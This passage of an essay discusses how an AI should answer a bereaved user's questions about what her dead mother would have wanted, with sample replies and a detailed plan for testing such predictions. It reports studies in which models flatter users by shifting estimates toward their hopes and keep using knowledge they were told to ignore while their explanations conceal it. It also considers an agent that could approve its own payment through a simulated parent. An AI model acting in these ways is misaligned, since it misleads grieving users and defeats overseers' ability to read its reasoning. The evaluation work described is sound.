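The companion chatbot laws that California and New York passed in 2025 may apply to griefbots, but they don't cover whether a griefbot may advise someone in a dead parent's name. They require operators to tell users they are not talking to a human (in California, only where people could be misled) and to have a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. China's internet regulator came closer to the subject in a draft published in December 2025, which would have barred human-like AI services from imitating elderly users' relatives. That wording would have barred a service from simulating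 Maya's mother for her father, but not for Maya.

### A procedure for answering

The following steps would suit a general chatbot, or a griefbot that has just left its role.

1. Work out whose decision it is and what a mistake would cost. If it isn't clear whether Maya wants her mother's advice, her hopes or her blessing, ask.
2. Ask what Ruth said or wrote about it, when, and to whom.
3. Separate the record from inference. Quote Ruth's own words, describe Maya's memories as memories, and call a guess a guess.
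4. Give a rough estimate and the main evidence for it, or tell Maya that there isn't enough to go on.
5. Point out the evidence against what Maya seems to be hoping for.
6. Ask what Maya herself wants.
7. Leave the choice with her.

The AI asks what Maya wants only after giving its estimate, because language models tend to shift towards an answer the user has asked for. But she will often reveal her hopes in her first message, which is partly why the fifth step is included. The AI should make sure she hears about her mother's last winter if she is excited about the job, or about Canada if she is dreading it.

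An AI that went through all seven steps every time would be exhausting. If Maya asks whether her mother would have liked the new curtains, one sentence is enough. When she asks about the job, the AI might ask one question, wait for the answer, and cover the rest over several messages. It should also drop the subject if Maya says she only wanted to talk about her mum.

The AI also has to choose between giving an estimate and abstaining. It should lean towards abstaining when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and when most of the evidence comes from someone with a stake in the answer. If it abstains, it should tell Maya why.

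The AI can leave the choice with Maya and still raise its own concerns. Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position as warning people before letting them make foolish choices. If Maya is about to accept the job without working out who will check on her father, the AI should point this out in its own voice. It would be manipulative to have simulated Ruth say it because Maya is more likely to listen to her mother.

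### When to stop predicting

If Maya writes that she can't go on, or that she wants to be with her mother, the AI should immediately stop playing her mother. It should ask whether she is safe, tell her how to reach a crisis service, and encourage her to contact someone she trusts. Staying in the role might sometimes persuade a person to get help, but a language model could also write "I'll always be waiting for you". Even if that would comfort Maya at another time, she might now read it as an invitation to die.

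Distress can also show quietly, in a question someone keeps asking. One of Manning's participants had a relative who, months after a death, still asked how the dead person could have done this to him. She feared he would become addicted to asking a griefbot, because "no answer would ever be enough." Another prediction is unlikely to help in such a case. The AI could gently mention that the question has come up several times, and ask what makes it so hard to let go of.

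The AI should also stop when the prediction would decide someone else's medical care. If Maya's father can't speak for himself, the people deciding for him need evidence of his own wishes rather than a simulation of his wife. Ruth's messages may contain some, such as a text complaining that he won't let a carer near him. The AI can look for such evidence and suggest that Maya show it to the people making the decision.

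The AI should not predict what Ruth meant in a will or other legal document. Morris and Brubaker imagine that a griefbot might one day settle disputes over a will's meaning. But the heirs, who have money at stake, are likely to supply much of the record the griefbot relies on. Spitale and Germani would exclude legal uses altogether. The AI can still explain what a clause usually means, help find the original document, and advise Maya to see a lawyer.

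### Why a simulated yes is not permission

An AI agent could act on a prediction before anyone has questioned it. Morris and Brubaker leave open whether such an agent should manage a dead person's trusts or represent them in a legal dispute. Such an agent should at least never treat the simulated person's consent as permission.

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranked the contents of a conversation by authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. The model's own messages, the output of other software and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher up grants it. Mowshowitz finds the ranking essentially unchanged in the 2026 version.

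Suppose Maya's assistant asks a simulated Ruth whether to pay the deposit on a care home, and the simulation replies, "Yes, love, get him settled." Ruth hasn't agreed to anything. The reply came from software, either a separate griefbot or the model that runs the assistant, and in the second case the assistant has in effect approved its own payment.

Maya might try to get round this by telling the assistant to do whatever her simulated mum says. She is entitled to give that instruction about her own money, but the assistant should still check with her before doing anything hard to undo. It should ask in its own voice and state the amount, the deadline and whether she can get the money back. Maya may have no authority over her father's move, and telling the assistant to obey a simulation of his wife doesn't create any.

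Even a genuine quotation from Ruth is not an order. If her letter reads "sell the car when I'm gone", the agent can show it to Maya and her father. Whoever is legally responsible for Ruth's property then decides whether to sell.

### Replies to Maya's three questions

The details of Ruth's record in these sample replies are invented. Maya first asks where to scatter her mother's ashes, and the AI has found no instructions.

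> I couldn't find anything your mum wrote about her ashes, but she mentions the beach at Easter three times, and once she calls it the only place she ever properly switched off. So I think she'd have liked it, but that's a guess, because she was writing about a holiday. Did she ever talk about it with you or your dad? And could he get down there to visit?

The AI can offer a guess here because the matter was Ruth's own and a pleasant memory of a place is at least relevant.

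When Maya asks whether her father should move to a care home, the AI does not predict what Ruth would have wanted.

> Your mum did once text that she'd go mad in a care home, but she'd just been to see a friend and seems to have been talking about herself. We can't tell from that what would be right for your dad, and she never knew about his falls. Have you been able to ask him what he wants? If you tell me what worries you most about him being at home, I can help you plan that conversation and work out what to ask his doctor.

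Finally, Maya, who has already said how excited she is, asks whether to take the job. She has been chatting with a simulated Ruth, so the AI stops playing Ruth before it answers.

> I'm going to stop being your mum for a minute, because this is a big decision and I don't want to put words in her mouth. She told a friend she regretted turning down Canada, and she urged your cousin to take the job in Melbourne. But in her last winter she told you three times how glad she was to have you close, and your cousin wasn't leaving a widowed dad behind. I think she'd have been a little more likely to encourage you than not, but I wouldn't base the decision on that. I know you're hoping to go, so I think those winter calls deserve some thought too. If she'd never said anything either way, what would you want to do?

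The phrase "a little more likely" fits the invented odds used earlier, in which the Melbourne letter and the winter remarks cancel out and leave the starting estimate of 60%. If Maya had said that a wrong answer would be far worse than no answer, the AI should have given her the evidence without an estimate.

Maya might reply that she has already made up her mind and only wants to know whether her mother, Ruth, would have forgiven her. The AI could remind her how Ruth reacted to her earlier decisions. Perhaps Ruth objected for a week when Maya left home and then turned up with a box of saucepans.

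### Is this too cold?

Someone who asks to hear from her mother and gets an assessment of the evidence instead may feel rejected. Manning's participants described the third-person version as "awkward" and "a little inhuman". The grandson who asked about his path disliked that it introduced itself as a representative of his grandfather.

But some participants found warmth in the third-person version. One said her only emotional moment came when a line in it about how it hurts to grow up fast reminded her of her mother's experience. The grandson was pleased with the third-person reply to his question. Much of the coldness probably comes from official-sounding language, which an AI can avoid. It can call Ruth "your mum", quote her jokes, and leave out phrases like "based on the available data".

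The AI can also wait before it answers. If Maya asks on the night after the funeral what her mother, Ruth, would want her to do, she may not be asking about a decision. A kind reply would be short, and might just ask what Ruth was like.

Some people will still want the voice and will find it painful when the AI answers in the third person. They might reasonably prefer a chatbot that never leaves its role when they talk about old times. When they have a decision to make, though, the warmer reply may also invent their mother's opinion. Ruth's own words can be warm too, and if Maya wants to hear from her mother, the AI can show her the letter about Melbourne.

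## How to test an AI's answers about the dead

The replies suggested for Maya sound sensible, but Ruth can't say whether they are right. To find out how well an AI does this task, developers have to get the correct answers from another source or use tests that don't need them.

Medical researchers have a milder version of this problem. Earp and colleagues point out that nobody can check a prediction with a patient who has lost capacity, and that even a patient who recovers may not give the answer she would have given before. Besides the usual experiments with imaginary illnesses, they suggest questioning people shortly before they lose capacity, where possible, and comparing their answers with predictions from earlier data.

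### Asking a parent who is still alive

In a living-pair test, a daughter describes her living mother to the AI, much as Maya would describe Ruth, and adds any messages her mother agrees to share. The AI predicts how the mother will answer a set of questions. The mother answers them privately, without seeing the description or the predictions. She answers the same questions again two weeks later, which shows how consistent her views are.

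The mother should answer separately about what she would advise and what she could accept.

The nearest existing experiment had a discouraging result. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), an AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers from the interviews. It predicted 40.0% correctly, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person. Always guessing the other participants' most common answer would have been right 40.7% of the time.

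Su and colleagues then had another AI model look for the cause of 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's real choice over the alternatives. The interviews did contain personal information, since they helped GPT-5 guess people's personality types, but not the kind needed to predict their choices in a dilemma. A living-pair test should include a similar check so that developers know whether to improve the model or collect better evidence.

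Those participants described themselves. In a living-pair test, the AI would have to work from a daughter's description of her mother, including any mistakes, which makes the task harder and closer to Maya's. The test can show whether the AI predicts the mother's answers better than the daughter does, but not what the mother would say if the job were real and her daughter had started packing.

### Predicting a choice from old papers

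In a dated-archive test, an AI predicts decisions that a dead person made. Suppose a family has forty years of a grandmother's letters, which show that she refused an offer for her house in 1987. Researchers give the AI everything she wrote before the offer, describe her options, and ask how likely she was to sell. They then compare its estimate with the decision recorded in her later letters.

Letters of advice would be even more useful. If the grandmother wrote to her son in 1991 urging him not to leave his job, researchers could hide that letter and ask the AI to predict her advice from the earlier ones. Her advice about his job is closer to Maya's question about the job than any decision about a house is.

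Researchers should choose the decisions by a fixed rule, such as including every change of job or home mentioned in the letters. Otherwise they may pick the most dramatic ones. They also have to remove clues that relatives added later. For example, a folder labelled "Last years at Elm Road" reveals that a woman deciding whether to sell her house there didn't sell it.

An archive shows what someone did, but not always what she wanted, since she may have had little choice. People who leave forty years of letters are also unusual. Older material may not help much either. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of private messages from one living volunteer to imitate their writing. Adding older messages made the imitation's wording more accurate going back about eight years, but beyond that accuracy levelled off and dipped slightly.

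### When the AI already knows the answer

If the dead person was famous, her biography may be in the AI's training data. This problem, called leakage, also affects tests on living public figures. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used language models to predict real politicians' votes and notes that the politicians are probably in the training data. It also tested counterfactual debates, which are a useful check because there is no real vote the model could have learned.

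Telling the AI to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did much better on events covered by their training data than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. At least about 98% of the models' written explanations did not refer to later events, so reading them would not have revealed that the models were using knowledge they had been told to ignore.

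One comparison makes it unlikely that the later questions were simply harder. On the same questions about late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, had a worse score of 0.204.

The safest archive is one that nobody has published or put online. If the AI can search the web, the search tool should block material from after a date limit that the model cannot change, as in *OracleProto* (2026). Researchers shouldn't rely on a model's stated training cutoff, because *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that models often have several partial cutoffs.

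Even if the test uses private letters, the AI's training data includes what happened to house prices after 1987. A model trained only on old text might avoid this problem, but such models are hard to make. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions one trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the words "Digitized by Google".

### Living mothers and remembered ones

Li and Lan found that people came to idealise the dead they simulated. A volunteer whose mother is alive may describe her more realistically, because they may still argue with her. An AI that does well with the volunteer's description could therefore do worse with Maya's, which may be idealised.

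Researchers could estimate part of this difference by asking volunteers to describe their living mothers twice, once plainly and once as if for a eulogy. Each mother's own answers stay the same, so if the AI predicts them less accurately from the eulogy-style description, the change in description caused the drop.

A closer test would take years. Parents would answer the questions now and seal their answers. After a parent's death, the child could choose to write a description of the parent. The AI would use it to predict the parent's answers, and researchers would compare those predictions with the sealed answers. This would test the AI on a mourner's memories, though the parent's views might have changed since they sealed their answers. The child should also decide whether to hear the result, because some people would rather not learn that their mother had wanted them to stay.

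### Tests that need no right answer

If an AI changes its estimate of Ruth's advice because Maya sounds happier, it is making a mistake regardless of what Ruth would have said. The following tests check for this kind of mistake. A model could pass them all and still be wrong about Ruth, so they can't replace tests against real answers.

| Test | Input | Expected behaviour | Score | How a poor model could pass |
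|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The same record, with Maya hoping to go and then hoping to stay | The estimate stays the same | Gap between the two estimates | It always answers 50% |
| Removal | The record with and without one important item | Confidence falls when support for the answer disappears | Share of cases where the estimate moves the right way | It is less confident whenever the record is shorter |
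| Substitution | Another mother's record in place of Ruth's | The estimate fits the new record | Accuracy with the right record minus accuracy with the wrong one | It reacts only to age or occupation |
| Rewording | The same question in different words | The estimate stays the same | Spread of the estimates | It ignores Ruth and answers for mothers in general |
| Pressure | Maya objects over several turns, then offers real evidence | It holds firm until the evidence arrives | Share of unjustified changes and share of justified ones | It never changes its mind, which looks good if only firmness counts |

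**Reversal.** *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) uses reversal to test everyday advice. Researchers find which side a model takes when the user is neutral, then ask again with the user preferring the opposite side but giving no new argument. A test of Maya's question should include neutral, excited and anxious versions. If the AI gives a 60% chance of "go" when she is neutral, 72% when she is excited and 45% when she is anxious, her wishes have moved the estimate by 27 points.

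Testing only one side of a question can make a consistent preference look like flattery. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed 90% of the time with users who preferred books to films, but it disagreed about as often with users who preferred films, so it was consistently favouring books. Similarly, an AI that tells an excited Maya to go might have told her the same thing if she had been anxious.

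The real Ruth might have taken Maya's mood into account, so the tester should ask what Ruth would have advised before she knew how Maya felt.

The **removal** test takes out a piece of evidence and checks how the estimate changes. In the earlier invented example, the starting estimate is 60% and the Melbourne letter raises it to 75%, so taking the letter out should bring it back to 60%. If the record also contains the winter phone calls, which cancel out the letter, taking out the calls should raise the estimate from 60% to 75%. A model that just becomes less confident as the record gets shorter would fail this second check. Researchers should also check that removing something irrelevant, such as a recipe, doesn't change the estimate.

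This test matters because models readily go beyond what they have been told. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and set them tasks such as choosing a gift or describing the person's flat. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person relied on stereotypes or had no basis. The rate was 27% on the most concrete tasks and 59% on the most imaginative.

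Models' reports of their own unsupported claims are a poor way to compare the models. Those that reported the fewest tended to make the most, though with only 12 models this pattern is uncertain. The reports were more useful for ranking a single model's claims from better to worse.

A tester can replace a person's memories with someone else's and check whether the AI's answers get worse. In *HEART-Bench*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 11 characters with 1,000 memories each and asked 16 models which of four responses a character would choose. On 176 of the questions, the models averaged 42.6% correct with the character's relevant memories, 36.7% with random memories of the same character, and 23.5% with another character's memories, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The wrong options were other characters' responses, so the borrowed memories may have led the models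 to one of them.

The substitute should resemble Ruth closely. If researchers replace a cautious retired nurse with a young stuntwoman, a model could adjust its answer based on occupation alone. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of a person's records with someone else's on a similar subject and of similar length, and compares how much each helps the model predict the person's real response. If the stranger's record helps just as much, the original was only a useful example. For Ruth, the replacement could be a letter in which another retired nurse advises her own niece.

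Researchers should also count the individual cases in which the right profile does better than the wrong one. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) compared the two across 20 countries. Giving the system the wrong country's profile made its results worse on average, but the right profile did better in only 10 to 12 of the countries.

A tester can check whether wording affects the AI's estimates by asking for the chance that Ruth would have told Maya to take the job and, separately, the chance that she would not have. The two should add up to 100%. If the AI answers 65% and 55%, the wording has affected at least one of the estimates.

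The new wording must not reveal which answer the user wants. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports earlier findings that models' measured sycophancy changes substantially when users assert something instead of asking it. "Mum would have said go, wouldn't she?" suggests the answer the user wants, so it belongs in the reversal test.

A model that ignores the record could do very well on the rewording test. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a similar problem. Describing someone as a risk-taker shouldn't change the model's choice of phone case, but a model that ignores the description will also keep its choice the same. The paper therefore adds a question about business risk, where the answer should change. Rewording and substitution tests can be combined in the same way.

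Maya might push back with a bare challenge, such as "Are you sure?", or an opposing opinion, such as "I think she'd have said go." Tests should include both, because *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that eleven leading models' rankings under one were almost unrelated to their rankings under the other. Researchers should also run a matching conversation without objections, as Mishra and colleagues did in CareDistance, because answers can drift even without pushback.

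After several objections, Maya should produce a new letter in which Ruth begs a friend's daughter not to emigrate. A good AI would then lower its estimate. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an existing test, SYCON Bench, because its simulated users never give a valid reason to change an answer, so a model that would ignore such a reason gets the same credit as one that would respond to it.

A five-turn test may be too short to reflect how someone talks to a griefbot every evening. *SPINE* (2026) tests models for up to 25 turns and bases each challenge on the model's last reply. This is more realistic than a fixed script, but it means different models face different objections.

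### A small test plan for Maya's questions

Researchers could start with 100 pairs, each a parent and a grown child from a different family.

1. The child describes the parent, adds messages the parent has agreed to share, and predicts the parent's answers.
2. The parent chooses a place for their own ashes, says whether a surviving partner who had fallen twice should move to a care home, and says whether they would encourage the child to take a job abroad. The parent answers again two weeks later.
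3. The AI gives a probability for each option and writes a reply to the child, or abstains.
4. Researchers run the reversal, removal, substitution, rewording and pressure tests on the same records.
5. Human graders assess the written replies.

The written replies matter because Dey and colleagues found that models often picked a suitable reply from a list but wrote a worse one themselves. Researchers should settle the questions and scoring before they see any results. They should also report the results for each of the three questions separately, because an AI that can guess a favourite beach may still be poor at guessing a parent's advice.

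These invented results for the job question show why the baselines matter.

| Method | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always predicting the most common answer, "encourage" | 70 |
| The AI without the record | 69 |
| The parent's own child | 72 |
| The AI with the record | 75 |
| The parent's first answer, used to predict the second | 88 |

The AI seems to have come first among the predictors, but the margin of error for 70% accuracy on 100 independent cases is:

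1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.09

So the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. Halving the margin would take 400 cases.

Comparing two methods on the same parents is more precise than comparing them on separate groups, but this result is still inconclusive. Suppose the AI was right about 14 parents the "encourage" rule got wrong, and wrong about 9 the rule got right. The AI leads by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the record may not have helped.

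A larger study should still look closely at people like these 14, because the rule can never identify a parent who would not have encouraged their child to go.

Cases also have to be independent, so running Ruth's case 100 times would give researchers only one case. If 100 answers came from 20 parents who each answered five questions, some parents would probably be easier to predict than others across all five. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between the results for the same parent, the 100 answers would be worth about 56 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow to 12 points.

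Researchers can compare Brier scores to check calibration. Always giving "encourage" a 70% chance would score 0.21 here, so the AI should score lower. Sorting 100 predictions into five equal bands of confidence would leave 20 in each, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so two broad bands would be more sensible. Researchers should also report how often the AI abstained, since it can raise its accuracy by answering only the easy questions.

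### Who should grade the replies

Strangers can be poor judges of whether a simulation resembles someone. In the study by Guo and colleagues, seven friends of the volunteer and five strangers ranked real and simulated answers by how plausibly they came from the volunteer. The strangers ranked one of the simulations above the real answers, while the friends most often ranked the real answers first.

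Strangers can still check whether a claim appears in Ruth's letters. They could sort each claim into the four categories that Sun and colleagues used: stated in the evidence, reasonably inferred from it, based on a stereotype, or invented. An invented claim should count against the AI even if it is true, because the AI had no way to know it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists signs of sycophancy that graders could add to the sheet. One is omission, such as leaving out the winter phone calls because Maya wouldn't want to hear about them. Another is certainty matching, where the AI sounds as sure as the user. The graders shouldn't know which model wrote a reply. At least two graders should assess each reply, so that researchers can measure how often the graders agree.

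AI judges are cheaper, but people should check a good share of their ratings. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated 0.53 with AI judges' ratings of their writing, but only 0.18 with human ratings. People and AI judges broadly agreed (0.59), so a routine check of that agreement would not have revealed the discrepancy.

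### Testing the effects on users

An accurate prediction could still lead someone to make a decision she later feels was not her own. Testing whether this happens would require a trial with bereaved people. Researchers could randomly assign them to one of three conversations about a real but minor decision, such as how to mark an anniversary. In one, the AI describes the evidence in the third person. In another, it gives a verdict in the dead person's voice. In the third, it discusses the decision without predicting what the dead person would have wanted.

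Asking people whether they liked the advice is not enough. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisors as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their final decisions about a donation did not differ from those of people who got no advice. They also rated the more sycophantic advisors as less manipulative, so a satisfaction survey could give an AI a higher score for the sycophancy researchers are trying to detect.

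The trial should measure at least the following:

- **Deference.** Participants say which way they are leaning before and after the conversation, and researchers later ask what they did. The AI also makes a prediction for the third group but keeps it hidden. If people in that group choose the predicted option just as often, the others may not have been deferring to it.
- **Sense of having chosen.** Participants say how far the decision felt like their own and explain it. Researchers check whether the explanation includes any reason besides what the simulation wanted.
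- **Regret.** Researchers ask after one month and six months, about how the person decided as well as how things turned out, since a good decision can end badly.
- **Memory accuracy.** Before the conversation, participants record facts about the dead person that relatives or documents can confirm. Later they take a quiz that includes details the AI invented. Researchers count how many of these details participants now remember as true.
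- **Grief.** Participants fill in a grief questionnaire before the trial, soon afterwards and months later. Like Manning and colleagues, researchers should record each participant's relationship to the dead person and the time since the death.

A short trial could underestimate how much people defer to a simulation, because trust may build over time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a helpful track record made AI advisors more persuasive but had no such effect for human advisors. If a simulated Ruth had been right about the roses for months, Maya might believe her too readily about the job. Some participants could therefore have several easy conversations before the important one.

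Telling people they are talking to an AI may not help much either. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared 266 people who knew they were talking to an AI with 254 whose partner was labelled as human. The two groups' decisions shifted by almost the same amount (1.06 and 1.03).

The trial would need far more people than the 16 in the study by Manning and colleagues. If half of one group followed the prediction and 65% of another did, researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

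Researchers could learn most about how much people defer to the AI by randomly telling some that their mother would have said "go" and others that she would have said "stay", but they shouldn't deceive mourners. They could instead run the experiment with volunteers whose living parents have agreed to it, and reveal the truth the same day. They should exclude anyone in crisis or very recently bereaved, let people leave at any time, and have a clinician available. At the end, they should tell participants which details the AI invented, even if some would rather keep believing them.

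These limits also restrict what the trial can show. No ethics committee should allow researchers to randomise whether a simulated mother tells her daughter to emigrate, so the evidence would come mainly from small decisions, such as those about anniversaries and gardens. For larger decisions, researchers could follow people who already use griefbots, but people who choose to consult one may differ from those who don't.

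### What existing benchmarks leave out

Existing benchmarks cover parts of Maya's situation. *HEART-Bench* tests whether models can infer a character's choices from memories. The best model reached 64.0% on 150 of its questions, while psychology students with the same information averaged 80.8%. But the characters are invented, and experts decided what each would do. The public digital-twin dataset from Peng and colleagues has answers from real people, but those people described themselves.

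Tests of emotional support cover grief but not predictions about the dead. One case in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concerns a man whose partner miscarried three months ago and who wants someone to accept that his grief counts, not offer him strategies. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) looks at which mental health treatments models recommend, including for bereaved patients and their caregivers. An AI could comfort the man and suggest suitable counselling but still invent an opinion for Maya's mother.

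CareDistance comes closer, but its patients are alive and its correct answers come from clinical sources. No published benchmark seems to cover a person who describes a dead relative, hopes for a certain answer and then has to make a decision.

Building such a test would require private family messages and parents' frank answers about their children. Publishing these records would expose the families and let later models train on the answers. The researchers could instead keep the records private, run developers' models on them, and release only the scores.
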